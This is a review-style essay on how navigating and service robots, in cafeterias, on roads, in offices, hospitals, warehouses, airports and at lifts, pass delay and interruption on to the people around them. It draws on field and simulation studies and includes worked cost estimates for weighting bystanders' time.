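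In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested several planners and human remote control over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They classed a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot. A planner that predicted each person's movements separately was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs, compared with 21 of 108 for the most developed cooperative planner. A third planner, which simply slowed or stopped to avoid collisions, was always safe but could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

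These results show that cooperation helped the robot, but Trautman and colleagues didn't measure how it affected the diners. A robot that crosses a cafeteria quickly because people step aside shifts some of its delay to them. The researchers did observe that a completely stopped robot is hard to understand, because people can't tell whether it is waiting for them or switched off.

### When people make room for the robot

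With cooperative planning, a robot that expects people to give way may have less reason to do so itself. If it predicts that a group will part, its most efficient path may go straight through the middle. The group then parts because the robot is coming, which makes the prediction correct.

In a real-world experiment in *SHINE* (2024), one planner sped the robot up to pass in front of a person whose direct path was already clear, and the person had to curve around it. The SHINE planner took the robot behind the first person it met, so that person could keep walking straight. *Frozone* (2020) also avoids relying on cooperation, by steering the robot clear of areas where people are likely to make it freeze, while other robots ask people to move.

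Small details can also change how much of the avoiding each party does. In a simulation in *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025), a robot meets two people. In one version, the robot did 25 per cent of the avoiding in its encounter with one of them. When the researchers shifted the robot's goal slightly but kept its control method the same, its share rose to 61 per cent.

In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated sidewalks, crossings and bottlenecks with and without a robot, and measured delay as each pedestrian's extra travel time when the robot was present. They compared three ways of steering across 7,488 runs with a robot. A reactive robot adjusted late, an early-yielding robot pulled aside and waited, and a reciprocal robot assumed that both sides would adjust.

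| Steering method | Robot's travel time | Average pedestrian delay | Average delay for the worst-off tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 22.9 s | 1.25 s | 5.13 s |
| Early yielding | 28.4 s | 1.06 s | 4.42 s |
| Reciprocal | 24.2 s | 0.65 s | 2.80 s |

On these averages, early yielding was worse than reciprocal steering for both the robot and the pedestrians, so no weight on pedestrians' time would favour it. Reciprocal steering took the robot 1.3 seconds longer than reactive steering and saved each pedestrian 0.6 seconds. It is therefore worthwhile at weights above about 2.2 with one pedestrian, or about 0.7 with three. However, the reciprocal robot hit walls or other fixed objects in 7.1 per cent of runs.

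This seems to answer the worry about shifting the burden, but the simulated pedestrians in the main experiment were built to cooperate, using the same type of reciprocal steering as the robot. Their personalities came from a language model's answers about 600 invented people, and Tan and colleagues did not calibrate these against real pedestrians.

The simulation is more useful as a warning about testing. When Tan and colleagues gave the same 202 simulated people a deadline, the ranking of two steering methods reversed in 22.4 per cent of comparisons based on average pedestrian delay, but in only 8.6 per cent of those based on the robot's travel time. The deadline reduced pedestrians' delay around the reactive and reciprocal robots and increased it around the early-yielding one. A company that tracked only its robots' travel times would miss most of these effects.

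### Charging a car for discourtesy

Self-driving cars raised a similar problem. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that cars became more aggressive as their planners got better at modelling how people react. A car that can predict that a driver will brake can take advantage of this by cutting in. They therefore added a courtesy term to the car's cost:

total cost = own cost + λ · max(0, H − H₀)

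H is the human driver's cost given what the car does, H₀ is that driver's cost under a baseline, and λ is the weight. Like the losses-only version of the caring coefficient, the term penalizes harm but doesn't reward help.

In simulated lane changes, a car with λ at zero cut in closely and made the human driver brake. As λ rose, the car left a larger gap, or merged behind the driver if the driver was going fast enough.

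Sun and colleagues tried three baselines for H₀:

- the robot car isn't there
- the robot car does whatever is best for the human driver
- the robot car keeps doing what it was already doing

In the lane-change tests, all three baselines produced the same result. They differed when the human driver wanted to turn right and the robot car was coming straight through from the left. Under the first two, the driver would have turned immediately, so a courteous car slowed down to let the driver turn. Under the third, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car went first, which added no discourtesy.

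Suppose the driver's burden is 2 if they turn immediately and 5 if they wait, and braking is a burden of 2 for the robot car. If the baseline is an empty road, H₀ is 2 and going first adds a penalty of 3λ, so the car should yield when λ is above 2/3. If the baseline is a car that keeps going, H₀ is 5 and the penalty is zero, so the car goes first whatever the weight λ.

The same choice of baseline arises in a corridor. If a robot is driving down the middle and someone has to squeeze past, that person is worse off than in an empty corridor, but no worse off if the baseline is a robot that stays in the middle. The third baseline therefore favours a robot that was already in the way. The second has the opposite fault, because it can penalise a robot for not doing someone a favour. The empty corridor seems the fairest baseline for bystanders, since they didn't ask for the robot to be there.

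Later courtesy measures use other baselines. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) squares the difference between the human driver's speed and the speed limit, so a driver who prefers to go slowly would count as disrupted. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) again uses the other driver's behaviour without the robot car as the baseline, but it measures how much that behaviour changes, so a welcome change also counts as discourteous.

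High weights produced odd behaviour here as well. In one test, the robot car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle while a human driver was approaching. When λ was high enough, the robot car first backed up to block a third car from delaying the driver. Like the fence around the garden, this protected one party at another's expense. Sun and colleagues applied courtesy to only one human driver at a time and say it will be hard to be courteous to everyone.

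Sun and colleagues also describe the weight as difficult to set. One option is to learn it from people. They trained a model on 100 recorded lane changes from a Californian highway and tested it on another 53. The model matched human driving better with the courtesy term than without it. But they caution that human driving may not be the right thing for a car to copy, and suggest that a car might be more courteous than people are, particularly when it has no passengers. A parcel robot never has passengers, although someone may be waiting for the parcel.

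### Better predictions

All of these planners depend on predicting what people will do. Stratton and colleagues tested whether better predictions reduce disruption, using 80 participants, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse. Pairs of participants built towers of blocks at tables around a square space 3.5 metres wide, while a robot moved between the tables. Each pair did this five times, and the robot used a different prediction method each time. One method ignored people, one assumed they would stand still and one assumed they would keep walking at the same velocity. The other two, a neural network and a planner called CoHAN, allow for people and robots adjusting to each other.

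When prediction error was lower, people walked more smoothly but were slightly less productive at both sites. Prediction error had no clear link to discomfort or perceived workload. The robot that ignored people gave higher combined productivity than either cooperative method, but participants found it less comfortable than the robot with the neural network.

None of the methods predicted people's movements very well. Average errors ranged from 0.93 to 1.51 metres, which is a lot in a space 3.5 metres wide, and simply assuming constant velocity gave the lowest error at both sites. The study therefore can't show what highly accurate predictions would achieve, but it does show that average error is a poor guide to what people experience. For example, a prediction that underestimates someone's speed may lead the robot to cross in front of them and block their way.

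The participants also cooperated less than the robot did. Stratton and colleagues scored how much each party's movements helped to avoid a coming collision, with negative scores for making one more likely. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.183 and people averaged 0.024. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.032 and people averaged −0.041. People may have found the Michigan robot easier to ignore because it was smaller, weighing 24.5 kg compared with 227 kg for the one in Toulouse, but the sites differed in other ways too. In Michigan, people often reached around the robot to place a block, and the robot sometimes got stuck and repeatedly blocked their way.

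There was a trade-off between the robot's efficiency and people's. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and faster, more direct robot motion was associated with more discomfort. These are correlations, but they suggest that some disruption remains after a designer has made all the easy improvements.

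### Clearer motion and distracted walkers

A robot can also make its movements easier to predict. Researchers call motion "legible" if someone watching can quickly and confidently tell what the robot intends. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested legible motion with 45 people who repeatedly met a robot in a hallway 2 metres wide. Some versions of the robot signalled which end of the hallway it was heading for, others signalled which side it would pass on, and a plain version signalled nothing.

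The researchers measured clarity by how long before the closest approach the robot and the person were on course to pass with their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. This was 1.63 seconds with the best version, Social Momentum, 0.28 seconds with the plain robot, and 0.08 seconds with the robot that signalled its destination. Someone in a hallway can already guess which end a robot is heading for, but needs to know which side to pass on.

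One version signalled a side chosen at random, and it still settled encounters 1.22 seconds before the closest approach. An early signal therefore helped even though the side was often not the one people usually chose. But participants rated this version as less competent than the versions that adapted to the person.

The versions of the robot that signalled which side they would pass on also did more of the avoiding, so clarity can't explain all of the benefit. Still, the Social Momentum version did only 23 per cent of the avoiding, compared with 14 per cent for the plain robot. People did the rest, perhaps partly because they moved much faster than the robot, whose normal speed was 0.33 metres per second.

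Pedestrians are often distracted by a phone or their own thoughts. In a second study, another 45 people met the robot while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked at 0.96 metres per second, slower than the undistracted group's 1.11. With Social Momentum, encounters were settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the plain robot, and people made fewer abrupt changes of speed.

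However, the distracted participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. The reverse happened in the Woven City study, where people rated the lane change more highly but reached the end of the corridor no sooner. If Goyal and colleagues had used only questionnaires, they would have found no benefit for the distracted walkers.

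## Robots that interrupt people at work in an office and a hospital

People who meet a robot in a corridor can usually see it coming, and most lose a few seconds at worst. A robot that asks someone at work for something may disrupt them more, because the request breaks their concentration whether or not they agree to it. The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh depended on such requests. They carried objects and delivered messages between floors, but according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots*, they had no arms, so they couldn't press lift buttons.

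### Whom to ask for help

To help a CoBot take the lift, a person calls it, holds the doors, selects the floor and holds the doors again on arrival. This person starts as a bystander and becomes part of the task by agreeing to help, like a pedestrian who frees a stuck delivery robot. Under the EU's drone rules, a person must consent before they count as involved, but a robot has to interrupt someone to ask for their help, so even a person who refuses may lose their train of thought.

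If nobody is at the lift, the robot can wait or fetch someone from an office. Waiting delays the delivery but barely disturbs other people, since whoever turns up was going to press a button anyway. Fetching someone is quicker but interrupts their work. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, designed a planner to balance the delay against the interruption. In earlier work with Anind Dey, they found that office workers would leave their desks for chores such as moving chairs out of a robot's way.

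They first surveyed 50 people online, using maps of the building. Respondents usually wanted the robot to look for someone at the lift before trying an office, and 80 per cent were more willing to help if it had done so. Most would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17.4 per cent would come from anywhere in the building. Their willingness also depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had asked and how often it asked.

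People also disliked making unnecessary trips. If they found nobody else at the lift, 69 per cent would help again within eight hours, compared with 47 per cent if someone else had turned up who could have pressed the button.

The planner estimates the cost of trying each office and picks the cheapest. Leaving out a term for helpers who don't know how to do the job, the estimate is

T + a · [I + p · (B + h · U) + (1 − p) · F] + (1 − a) · F

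T is the cost of driving to the office, and a is the probability that the occupant is in. I is the cost of interrupting them, which depends on how busy they are and on how recently and how often the robot has asked. p is the probability that they agree, and B is the cost of going back to the lift together. U is the cost of an unnecessary trip, and h is its probability. F is a fixed cost for failing and having to try elsewhere.

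The formula adds I as soon as the robot asks, even if the answer is no, so it counts the loss to people who refuse. But I must be in the same units as the robot's travel, so it already includes a weight on disruption. The survey identified what makes an interruption worse, but not how many seconds of the robot's time an interruption is worth.

Under the formula, the robot also tends to ask people who rarely refuse. Suppose two office workers are in and equally busy, with T = 30, I = 20, B + hU = 20 and F = 200. One agrees 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The formula gives 88 for trying the first and 160 for trying the second, so the robot chooses the first, which has the lower value. If their willingness stays the same, it will keep doing so until I for that worker has risen from 20 to above 92. Without the terms for recent and frequent requests, the robot could keep interrupting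 the same obliging person.

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, by Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, examined how a robot could learn who is around and whose answers are reliable while it works. Later, *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, by Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, used data from an online study to separate how helpful a person generally is from the circumstances of a particular request. This distinction matters because an obliging worker may say yes at a bad moment. A robot that treats every yes as a sign of a good moment will underestimate how much it disrupts them.

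### How long to wait at the lift

Rosenthal and Veloso based their waiting rule on a classic problem about whether to rent skis or buy them. The robot waits about as long as it would take to fetch someone, then goes to fetch them. If fetching takes three minutes, the robot leaves after three minutes and spends at most six minutes in total, twice as long as if it had left at once.

They simulated two floors, using their own observations of how often people came to the lift. On one floor someone came about every five minutes, and on the other about every ten. A robot that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under three minutes, but interrupted somebody every time. Waiting at the lift first took longer, but it halved the number of offices visited on the busier floor and cut it by 20 per cent on the quieter one.

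If people arrive at random and fetching someone takes three minutes, these figures give the average delay for each interruption avoided. Waiting until someone arrives takes an average of five minutes on the busier floor, two minutes longer than fetching an office worker. On the quieter floor, waiting takes seven minutes longer than fetching. A designer who thinks an interruption is as bad as five minutes of robot delay should make the robot wait on the busier floor and go straight to an office on the quieter one.

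If arrivals are random, a robot that has already waited three minutes has the same expected wait ahead of it as when it started. So if waiting was the better choice at first, it still is. Rosenthal and Veloso found that a robot using a model of random arrivals never left the lift. Their rule is a safeguard, useful mainly when the robot doesn't know how busy the lift is.

The trials on the real robot were less informative. At first, a CoBot that only waited at the lift completed 66 deliveries between floors and found help in an average of one minute, because curious people were following it around. Once the novelty wore off, a CoBot with the new planner waited an average of 190 seconds before it went to look for someone. Rosenthal and Veloso compare this favourably with the five to ten minutes they expected from waiting alone, but the 190 seconds don't include the trip to an office and back.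 They didn't report how many people the robot interrupted in this trial or how those people felt about it.

### Waiting for a good moment

*Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects* (Banerjee, Silva and Chernova, 2018) describes a robot that uses its camera to estimate whether someone is concentrating, whereas an occupancy sensor can detect only that they are in their office. The software bases its estimate on where the person is facing, how they are holding their arms and what objects are near them. For example, someone with a coffee mug in a lounge is probably easier to interrupt than someone with a laptop.

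Banerjee and colleagues propose a scale of interruptibility from 1 to 4, with 0 for cases where the robot can't tell. At levels 3 and 4 the person is free. At level 2 the person is busy, but the robot may interrupt if necessary, and at level 1 it should not interrupt. Level 1 therefore works like a limit, while at level 2 the robot can weigh the interruption against the urgency of its job. Banerjee and colleagues treat that urgency as a separate judgement, and their software estimates only how interruptible the person is.

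In one experiment, 42 people built wooden structures from instructions, with breaks in between. A robot kept coming in to ask for help with a structure of its own. It stopped at a fixed spot in the room, waited, and then approached. The timing was random for a third of the participants. Software chose the moment for another third, and a hidden human operator watching through the robot's camera chose it for the rest.

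| | Random timing | Software timing | Human timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before approaching a busy person | 16.5 s | 49.4 s | 175 s |
| Average wait before approaching an idle person | 19.3 s | 10.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Share of interruptions during a building task | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored per person (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay before the person started helping (median) | 45.8 s | 43.0 s | 17.0 s |
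| Combined rating for timing and consideration (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that well-timed interruptions make the robot more efficient, but this is true of the human-timed robot only if we ignore the time it spent watching. It waited about 158 seconds longer than the random one before approaching a busy person, and typically got help only about 29 seconds sooner once it had asked. They leave out the watching time because a robot could use it to find somebody else to ask, which a robot with only one possible helper can't do. Waiting is therefore less of a problem for a robot with other people to ask or other work to do than for one stuck outside a lift with a parcel.

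The robot that ran on software did little better at its own task than the version that timed its requests at random. People ignored about as many of its requests and took almost as long to respond, but they rated it much more highly. Some praised it for waiting silently in front of the table when they were busy, although all three versions did that.

Bad timing didn't measurably reduce the participants' output either. They completed a similar number of tasks with all three versions, probably because they could ignore the robot until they reached a convenient point. Banerjee and colleagues also suggest that interruptions do fairly little harm to hands-on work. They did not measure how long people needed to get back into a task afterwards, which might be longer for a calculation than for building a wooden tower.

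Even people disagree about when to interrupt. The study used two human operators with the same instructions. One never interrupted a building task, while the other liked to approach just as a participant was finishing and was sometimes slightly early. People typically began helping after 10.1 seconds with the first operator and 22.7 seconds with the second. The timing of software trained to copy human judgement would therefore depend on whose judgement it copied.

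### One delivery robot on different wards

Banerjee and colleagues based their random timing on a hospital robot described in *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008). Mutlu and Forlizzi did fieldwork in a hospital where an autonomous robot called a TUG delivered to several units. The box-like machine drove through the corridors, used the lifts and announced its arrival. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog excerpt from a magazine report on the study, quotes one worker on the post-natal ward calling it "my buddy". Staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying.

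The robot behaved the same way on both wards, but its arrival had different consequences because the patients were different. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the research, Boinot explains that emergencies were less common on the post-natal unit and staff had less need to do several jobs at once. The unit also had a maintenance worker who didn't have to move patients and was always there to load the robot with linen. The robot was much harder to accommodate on oncology, because it arrived at a fixed time and needed someone to load it, while emergencies could upset any schedule.

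Mutlu and Forlizzi identified three sources of resistance on the medical units: staff had little tolerance for interruptions, they felt that using the robot burdened them more than it helped, and traffic and clutter in the corridors kept stopping it. These problems can make each other worse. A robot stuck behind a trolley may arrive after the person who was going to unload it has moved on to a patient, and then it has to interrupt someone else.

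Some of these staff were users, since they received deliveries. Others only had to clear a path or listen to the announcements. The same person could be a user in the morning and a bystander in the afternoon, so a hospital can't fix the problem by training only a fixed list of users.

Raising the weight on disruption wouldn't have been enough either, because the robot couldn't tell a good moment from a bad one. Suppose an announcement is as disruptive as a 10-second delay for a post-natal nurse and a 60-second delay for an oncology nurse, and coming back later takes the robot 30 seconds. With a weight of 1, the robot should announce itself on the post-natal ward and come back later on oncology. If it uses only the average disruption of 35 seconds, it will come back later on both wards and waste a net 20 seconds on every post-natal delivery. With a weight of 0.5, it will announce itself on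 both. No single weight gives the right behaviour on both wards unless the robot can tell them apart.

Knowing the ward would solve much of this without a camera or model of attention. Boinot similarly concludes from the study that robots should be designed around the working culture of each unit instead of the organization as a whole. *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2010) puts more emphasis on manners and says that robots that talk and move freely among people need appropriate social behaviours, but such behaviours wouldn't provide someone to load the linen.

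Riek, a roboticist at the University of California, San Diego, and co-authors report that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as once every six minutes, which increases the risk of errors that harm patients. Almost any further interruption there may be too many, and the disruption is not minor even if a robot needs only a few seconds of someone's attention.

Newer hospital robots have drawn similar complaints. In 2023 MultiCare, a hospital group based in Tacoma, Washington, introduced 14 Moxi robots to deliver supplies and carry laboratory samples. It had suspended the programme by 2025, according to Nurse.org's *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Nurses said the robots were annoying and got in the way, while managers said they didn't make financial sense. Yet Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that Moxi's makers founded their company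 on the idea that robots could cope with busy hallways and be "socially intelligent".

We can't tell from these news reports how much the nurses' annoyance contributed to the decision, but the two complaints are connected. Proof News reports that hospitals pay a recurring fee for Moxi, and that the maker's new owner expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital. If an hour of staff time costs $60, even the lower figure equals about nine hours of work a day. Time that nurses spend getting around a robot offsets some of the time it saves, which makes it harder for the hospital to recover the fee.

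Unlike a sidewalk delivery company, a hospital pays for the time of most of the people its robot delays, so it has a financial reason to care about disruption. But it has to notice the loss first, and delays of a few seconds won't appear on any timesheet. The financial reason also doesn't extend to patients and visitors, whose time the hospital doesn't pay for.

### When workers can't tell where a robot is going

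Like the pedestrians Høystad describes, workers may hesitate when they can't tell what a robot will do next. Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, combined five small studies at Amazon, where robots and workers move carts through the same warehouses. Unlike pedestrians or volunteers in a laboratory, these workers can't simply leave, and some share the floor with robots for whole shifts.

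When workers didn't know what a robot would do, they guessed from how it moved. One saw a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason and concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, though the worker didn't yet know whether it could detect people. Others noticed that a robot avoided obstacles and took this as evidence that it cared about safety. Such guesses may save people the effort of watching a robot, but a wrong guess can put them in its path.

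Workers have better information about each other. One of the researchers spent a shift moving carts through walkways mostly 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide, and found that people rarely used the voice and hand signals they had learned in training. They relied on glances and on what someone was carrying, since full pallets usually go towards the loading doors and empty pallet jacks go the other way. They also chose quieter routes, and sometimes made a U-turn to avoid passing anyone.

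People in shared spaces routinely acknowledge each other and make their own presence known, but most of these cues are missing with a robot. Abe and Colombino (2024), in *Encounters with indoor delivery robots*, analysed video from an office building with a fleet of delivery robots. They found very little mutual engagement between people and the robots, although at first glance people seemed to treat the robots as they treat each other. Someone who glances at a robot may not get the glance back they could expect from a colleague, and so may not learn whether it has detected them.

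Movement is a limited substitute. In *I Get It Already!*, Knight, Lee and colleagues sent a robotic chair towards people doing a puzzle at a standing desk and tested three gestures for asking them to make room. People moved out of the way in slightly under half the trials. When someone absorbed in a task stays put, they keep their concentration and the robot waits, which may be the right outcome if the chair's task isn't urgent.

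The Amazon workers wanted more explicit signals. They suggested turn signals, a beep at blind corners and a brief stop to show that the robot had noticed someone. One proposed a sign on the robot's back with the number of its destination. In a warehouse with many aisles, a worker who knows the destination can tell whether the robot will turn off before they meet, and can take another route if it won't. Signalling the destination did little to settle who would pass on which side in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, which used a hallway with only two ends.

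The workers also recommended that robots stay off-centre in the aisles, so that people can easily see which side is free. But in the pilot for the Woven City study, some people were anxious about a robot that kept to one side the whole way. The warehouse workers were mostly imagining or acting out these encounters, and Fraune and Knepper note that nobody has tested the workers' suggestions in the field. People may dislike a behaviour they asked for once they have to work next to a robot that does it.

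Under the workers' existing rule, whoever can move more easily does more of the avoiding. Someone with empty hands steps aside for a pallet, and someone moving a loaded pallet jack makes way for a cart because carts are harder to steer. This is close to a weighted sum in which everyone's effort counts equally. If stopping would delay a worker with a heavy cart by 10 seconds and an empty robot by 3, the robot should stop. If the robot has the heavy cart and the worker has empty hands, the robot should go first. But when researchers asked how an ideal robot would behave, workers wanted it to give people the right of way, which amounts to putting a weight above 1 on their own time.

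They also wanted robots to be consistent, and some said that a robot should not behave differently because a worker is in a hurry. This conflicts with giving priority to people with heavy loads or a poor view. A robot that adjusts to each person may save people time on average, but it is harder to predict, so everyone has to watch it more closely. Fraune and Knepper recommend giving people priority only where this doesn't make the robot seem inconsistent. A robot could do that by following a simple rule that workers can learn, such as always stopping for a loaded cart.

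At first, most workers in the last of the five studies asked only that the robots be predictable. They assumed that the robots were too simple to take people into account, and said they would be satisfied with adjusting their own movements. They asked for the right of way only after the researchers told them that future robots might be smarter.

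## Cleaning robots in public walkways and who gives way

People walking through a station or an airport may meet a cleaning robot only once and have a few seconds to work out who will move, whereas warehouse workers meet the same robots every shift and can learn how they behave. Raab, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces*, filmed such encounters between pedestrians and robots over two days in August 2023 in an underground passage in Ulm, Germany. They used two commercial machines, a cleaning robot about a metre high and a sweeper about 1.5 metres high. Each drove in circles part of the time and in an offset rectangular pattern the rest.

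### How often people changed course

Raab and colleagues analysed about two hours of video, in which 498 people walked all the way through the area. A coder recorded whether each person looked at the robot or at a phone, and whether they changed direction. A turn of less than 45 degrees counted as slight, one of 45 to 89 degrees as medium, and anything sharper as strong.

About 55 per cent of people changed course. Most of their turns were slight, and only 16 were strong. Of the 273 people who turned, 260 began turning more than 1.2 metres from the robot.

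The type of robot and its route both significantly affected how many people changed course. Around the sweeper, 64 per cent did, compared with 48 per cent around the smaller robot. The offset pattern caused 61 per cent to change course, and the circular one 48 per cent. The sweeper also had visible brushes and took up more of the passage, so its height may not be the reason for the difference. The offset pattern also covered more space than the circular one, and its frequent tight turns may have been harder to predict.

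Looking at a phone made no significant difference to whether people changed course. Half of the phone users did, compared with 55 per cent of everyone else. But there were only 38 phone users, and they included anyone who glanced at a phone and put it away before reaching the robot.

These figures are more useful for comparing robots than for measuring how much they disrupted people. The study had no baseline without a robot, so some of the 273 might have turned anyway. A second coder checked 12 per cent of the data, and the two coders agreed only moderately better than chance about who had changed course. Raab and colleagues also mention an earlier study at a train station, where only about a quarter of people avoided the smaller robot. They suggest that people had more room to avoid it in the Ulm passage.

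A slight turn also delays people very little. Suppose someone notices a robot 5 metres ahead, drifts a metre to the side by the time they reach it, and drifts back over the next 5 metres. This adds about 20 cm to their walk, or a sixth of a second at 1.2 metres per second. Even so, if a robot cleans just as well in circles, moving that way can spare people some of these turns. Having to stop delays people more than a slight turn does.

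### When a robot stops without giving way

Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots at a large European airport. They picked out noteworthy moments and analysed them second by second, so their work explains how encounters go wrong but not how often. One encounter in a hall went like this:

1. A couple and a mother with her child were walking towards the robot. The two groups were close together but not travelling together.
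2. The robot stopped in the middle of their path, although it would probably have been out of the way in time if it had kept going.
3. Both groups stopped too, and for a few seconds nobody moved.
4. The people started to walk around the robot, one group on each side.
5. The robot set off again, into the new path of the mother and child. They had to hurry to get past, and she pulled the child along by the hand.

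Brown and colleagues call this the "halting problem", a term from earlier research on self-driving cars. As in the cafeteria trials, people couldn't tell whether the stopped robot was waiting for them. The robot avoided a collision, but it made both groups stop and then made the mother and child hurry. If it had stayed still until they had passed, it would have lost a few more seconds, but they wouldn't have had to hurry.

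At a café, three people in a queue made room for a robot to pass between them, but it drove around the queue instead. It first headed for a small gap between the first and second people. The man in front stepped forward and the two women behind him stepped back. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side, so the second person moved again to widen the gap. The robot's steering wheel then spun right and left, and it turned and drove around the back of the queue, where the third person had to move out of its way.

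A person would have recognized the queue and walked around it. The robot also failed to recognize what people were doing outside the airport's toilets, where it drove between a waiting couple and their bags and later stopped in front of the door. At a gate, its collision avoidance left it stuck in the way of passengers leaving a plane, as happens when robots freeze in crowds, and a supervisor had to drive it away.

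Brown and colleagues acknowledge that most of the delays were short and that the airport considered the robots a success. But the cleaners had to supervise the robots and take over when they got too close to people, and the cleaners preferred to run them at night. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, similarly found that delivery robots get through streets partly because people accommodate them.

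### Asking people at a station to move

The people at the café had to guess what the robot was trying to do. A robot that can speak could ask them to move. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) tested several ways of doing this in two online studies, which they report in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*.

In the first study, 61 people, mostly students, imagined that they were putting luggage into a locker at a train station and blocking a cleaner's way. They had watched short videos of three robots, one of them the smaller model from Ulm, and of a human cleaner. Each person then judged five of 15 possible behaviours. These included:

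- waiting silently
- a polite request ("Would you please clear the way for me?")
- an explanation ("Please clear the way, as I have to clean here")
- a command ("Step aside!")
- a threat to call security

Every approach except the command got more people to say they would move than waiting did. Polite approaches worked better than hostile ones. About 86 per cent said they would move without first finishing with their luggage if the robot apologized or thanked them. Only 41 per cent said the same of a robot that drew other people's attention to them in a hostile way, and 11 per cent said they would not move for it at all. Only about 20 people judged each behaviour, so small differences between behaviours mean little.

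People found none of the behaviours more acceptable than waiting. They found polite requests and explanations about as acceptable, and commands and threats less so. A robot that has to ask should therefore ask politely and give a reason, which takes only a second or two longer than a command.

At the station, however, how acceptable people found a behaviour was not linked to whether they would move. People were more likely to move for a hostile robot if they felt it had the power in the situation. Babel and colleagues suggest that people in public may comply because they feel they are in a weaker position and that others are watching. A company therefore can't treat the number of people who step aside as evidence that they don't mind.

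In the second study, 93 people imagined that a robot needed to vacuum their kitchen while they prepared for a party. They were less willing to move than the people at the station, and about a third refused outright when the robot used a command or a threat. Nine said they would switch the robot off if it made a hostile request. People at home usually own the robot and can switch it off, but a passer-by at a station often can't.

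### Competing for a lift

The conflict is sharper at a lift, because someone has to wait. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024), 335 people watched videos of a delivery robot arriving at a lift that had room for either the robot or the participant. They imagined that they were in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. If the robot went first, they had to sit through a 30-second wait.

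The researchers told some people that the robot would give priority to humans, and others that it would not always do so. In a first encounter the robot said nothing, and between 34 and 48 per cent of each group were willing to let it go first. In a second encounter it either asked politely ("Would you please let me go first?") or gave a command ("Let me go first!"), and in both cases added that it urgently had to make a delivery before the food got cold. People said what they would do and then saw whether the robot waited or went in.

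| What people expected | What the robot did | Willing to let it go first after a polite request | Willing after a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives way | Gave way | 68% | 50% |
| It gives way | Went first | 62% | 56% |
| It goes first | Went first | 83% | 65% |

The polite request did better than the command in every row, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The command did make the robot significantly less acceptable, as did going first, whatever the robot had said. When Babel and colleagues asked people to imagine a human courier in the robot's place, more were willing to wait. In the group where the robot asked politely and gave way, for example, 86 per cent would have let a human go first, compared with 68 per cent for the robot.

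Neither the station study nor the lift study varied how urgent the robot's task was. The lift study cites earlier work by Boos, Sax and Reinhardt, who found that people were less willing to help a robot even when they considered its task more urgent. Yet Babel and colleagues chose a food delivery partly because they thought nearly everyone would give way in an emergency. Urgency may therefore matter little when a robot is delivering a hot meal but a great deal when it is carrying a defibrillator, and these experiments don't show how urgent a task must be before it makes a difference.

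### Should a robot ever insist?

A robot that always yields has a limit of zero on how long it may make a bystander wait so that it can go first, while a robot that sometimes insists on going first gives the bystander's time a finite weight. Suppose a robot and a person both want to use a lift, and whoever gives way loses 30 seconds. A designer who gives the person's time more weight than the robot's should make the robot wait. If the robot is carrying medicine and each second of its delay counts as four ordinary seconds of robot time, it should go first as long as a second of the person's time counts as fewer than four.

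People's ratings support yielding. At the station, waiting was at least as acceptable as anything the robot said, and people at the lift preferred the robot that let them go first. Yielding also protects people who can't easily move. Babel and colleagues worry about older adults and others who can't stand for long having to wait while a robot takes the lift. A robot that always yields will give way to them even if it doesn't recognize them.

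The airport videos show that yielding has to mean more than stopping. A robot that stops in a doorway still blocks it, so it may have to back away or go through the gap that people have already made for it. A rule that the robot must always go last would have made the café encounter worse, since the people in the queue were waiting for it to go.

The main argument for insisting is that a robot that always defers may get little done in a busy place. The lift study allows a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a new person is waiting for every ride, and 38 per cent of them let a silent robot go first, as in the group that expected it to give way and saw it do so. The robot then misses 1.6 rides on average and loses 49 seconds. If it asks politely and 68 per cent agree, the average delay falls by 35 seconds, to 14. Pushing in every time would save only those remaining 14 seconds.

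Those last 14 seconds would also cause the most resentment. People who are willing to wait will let the robot in when it asks, so insisting changes the outcome only for those who would have refused. In the lift study, some people wanted to go first despite the robot's polite request, then saw it take the lift anyway. They averaged 5.60 on a scale of anger and resistance, compared with 2.43 for people who had been willing to let it in. Some people who refuse may also have a good reason that the robot can't see, and asking lets them act on it if they feel free to say no.

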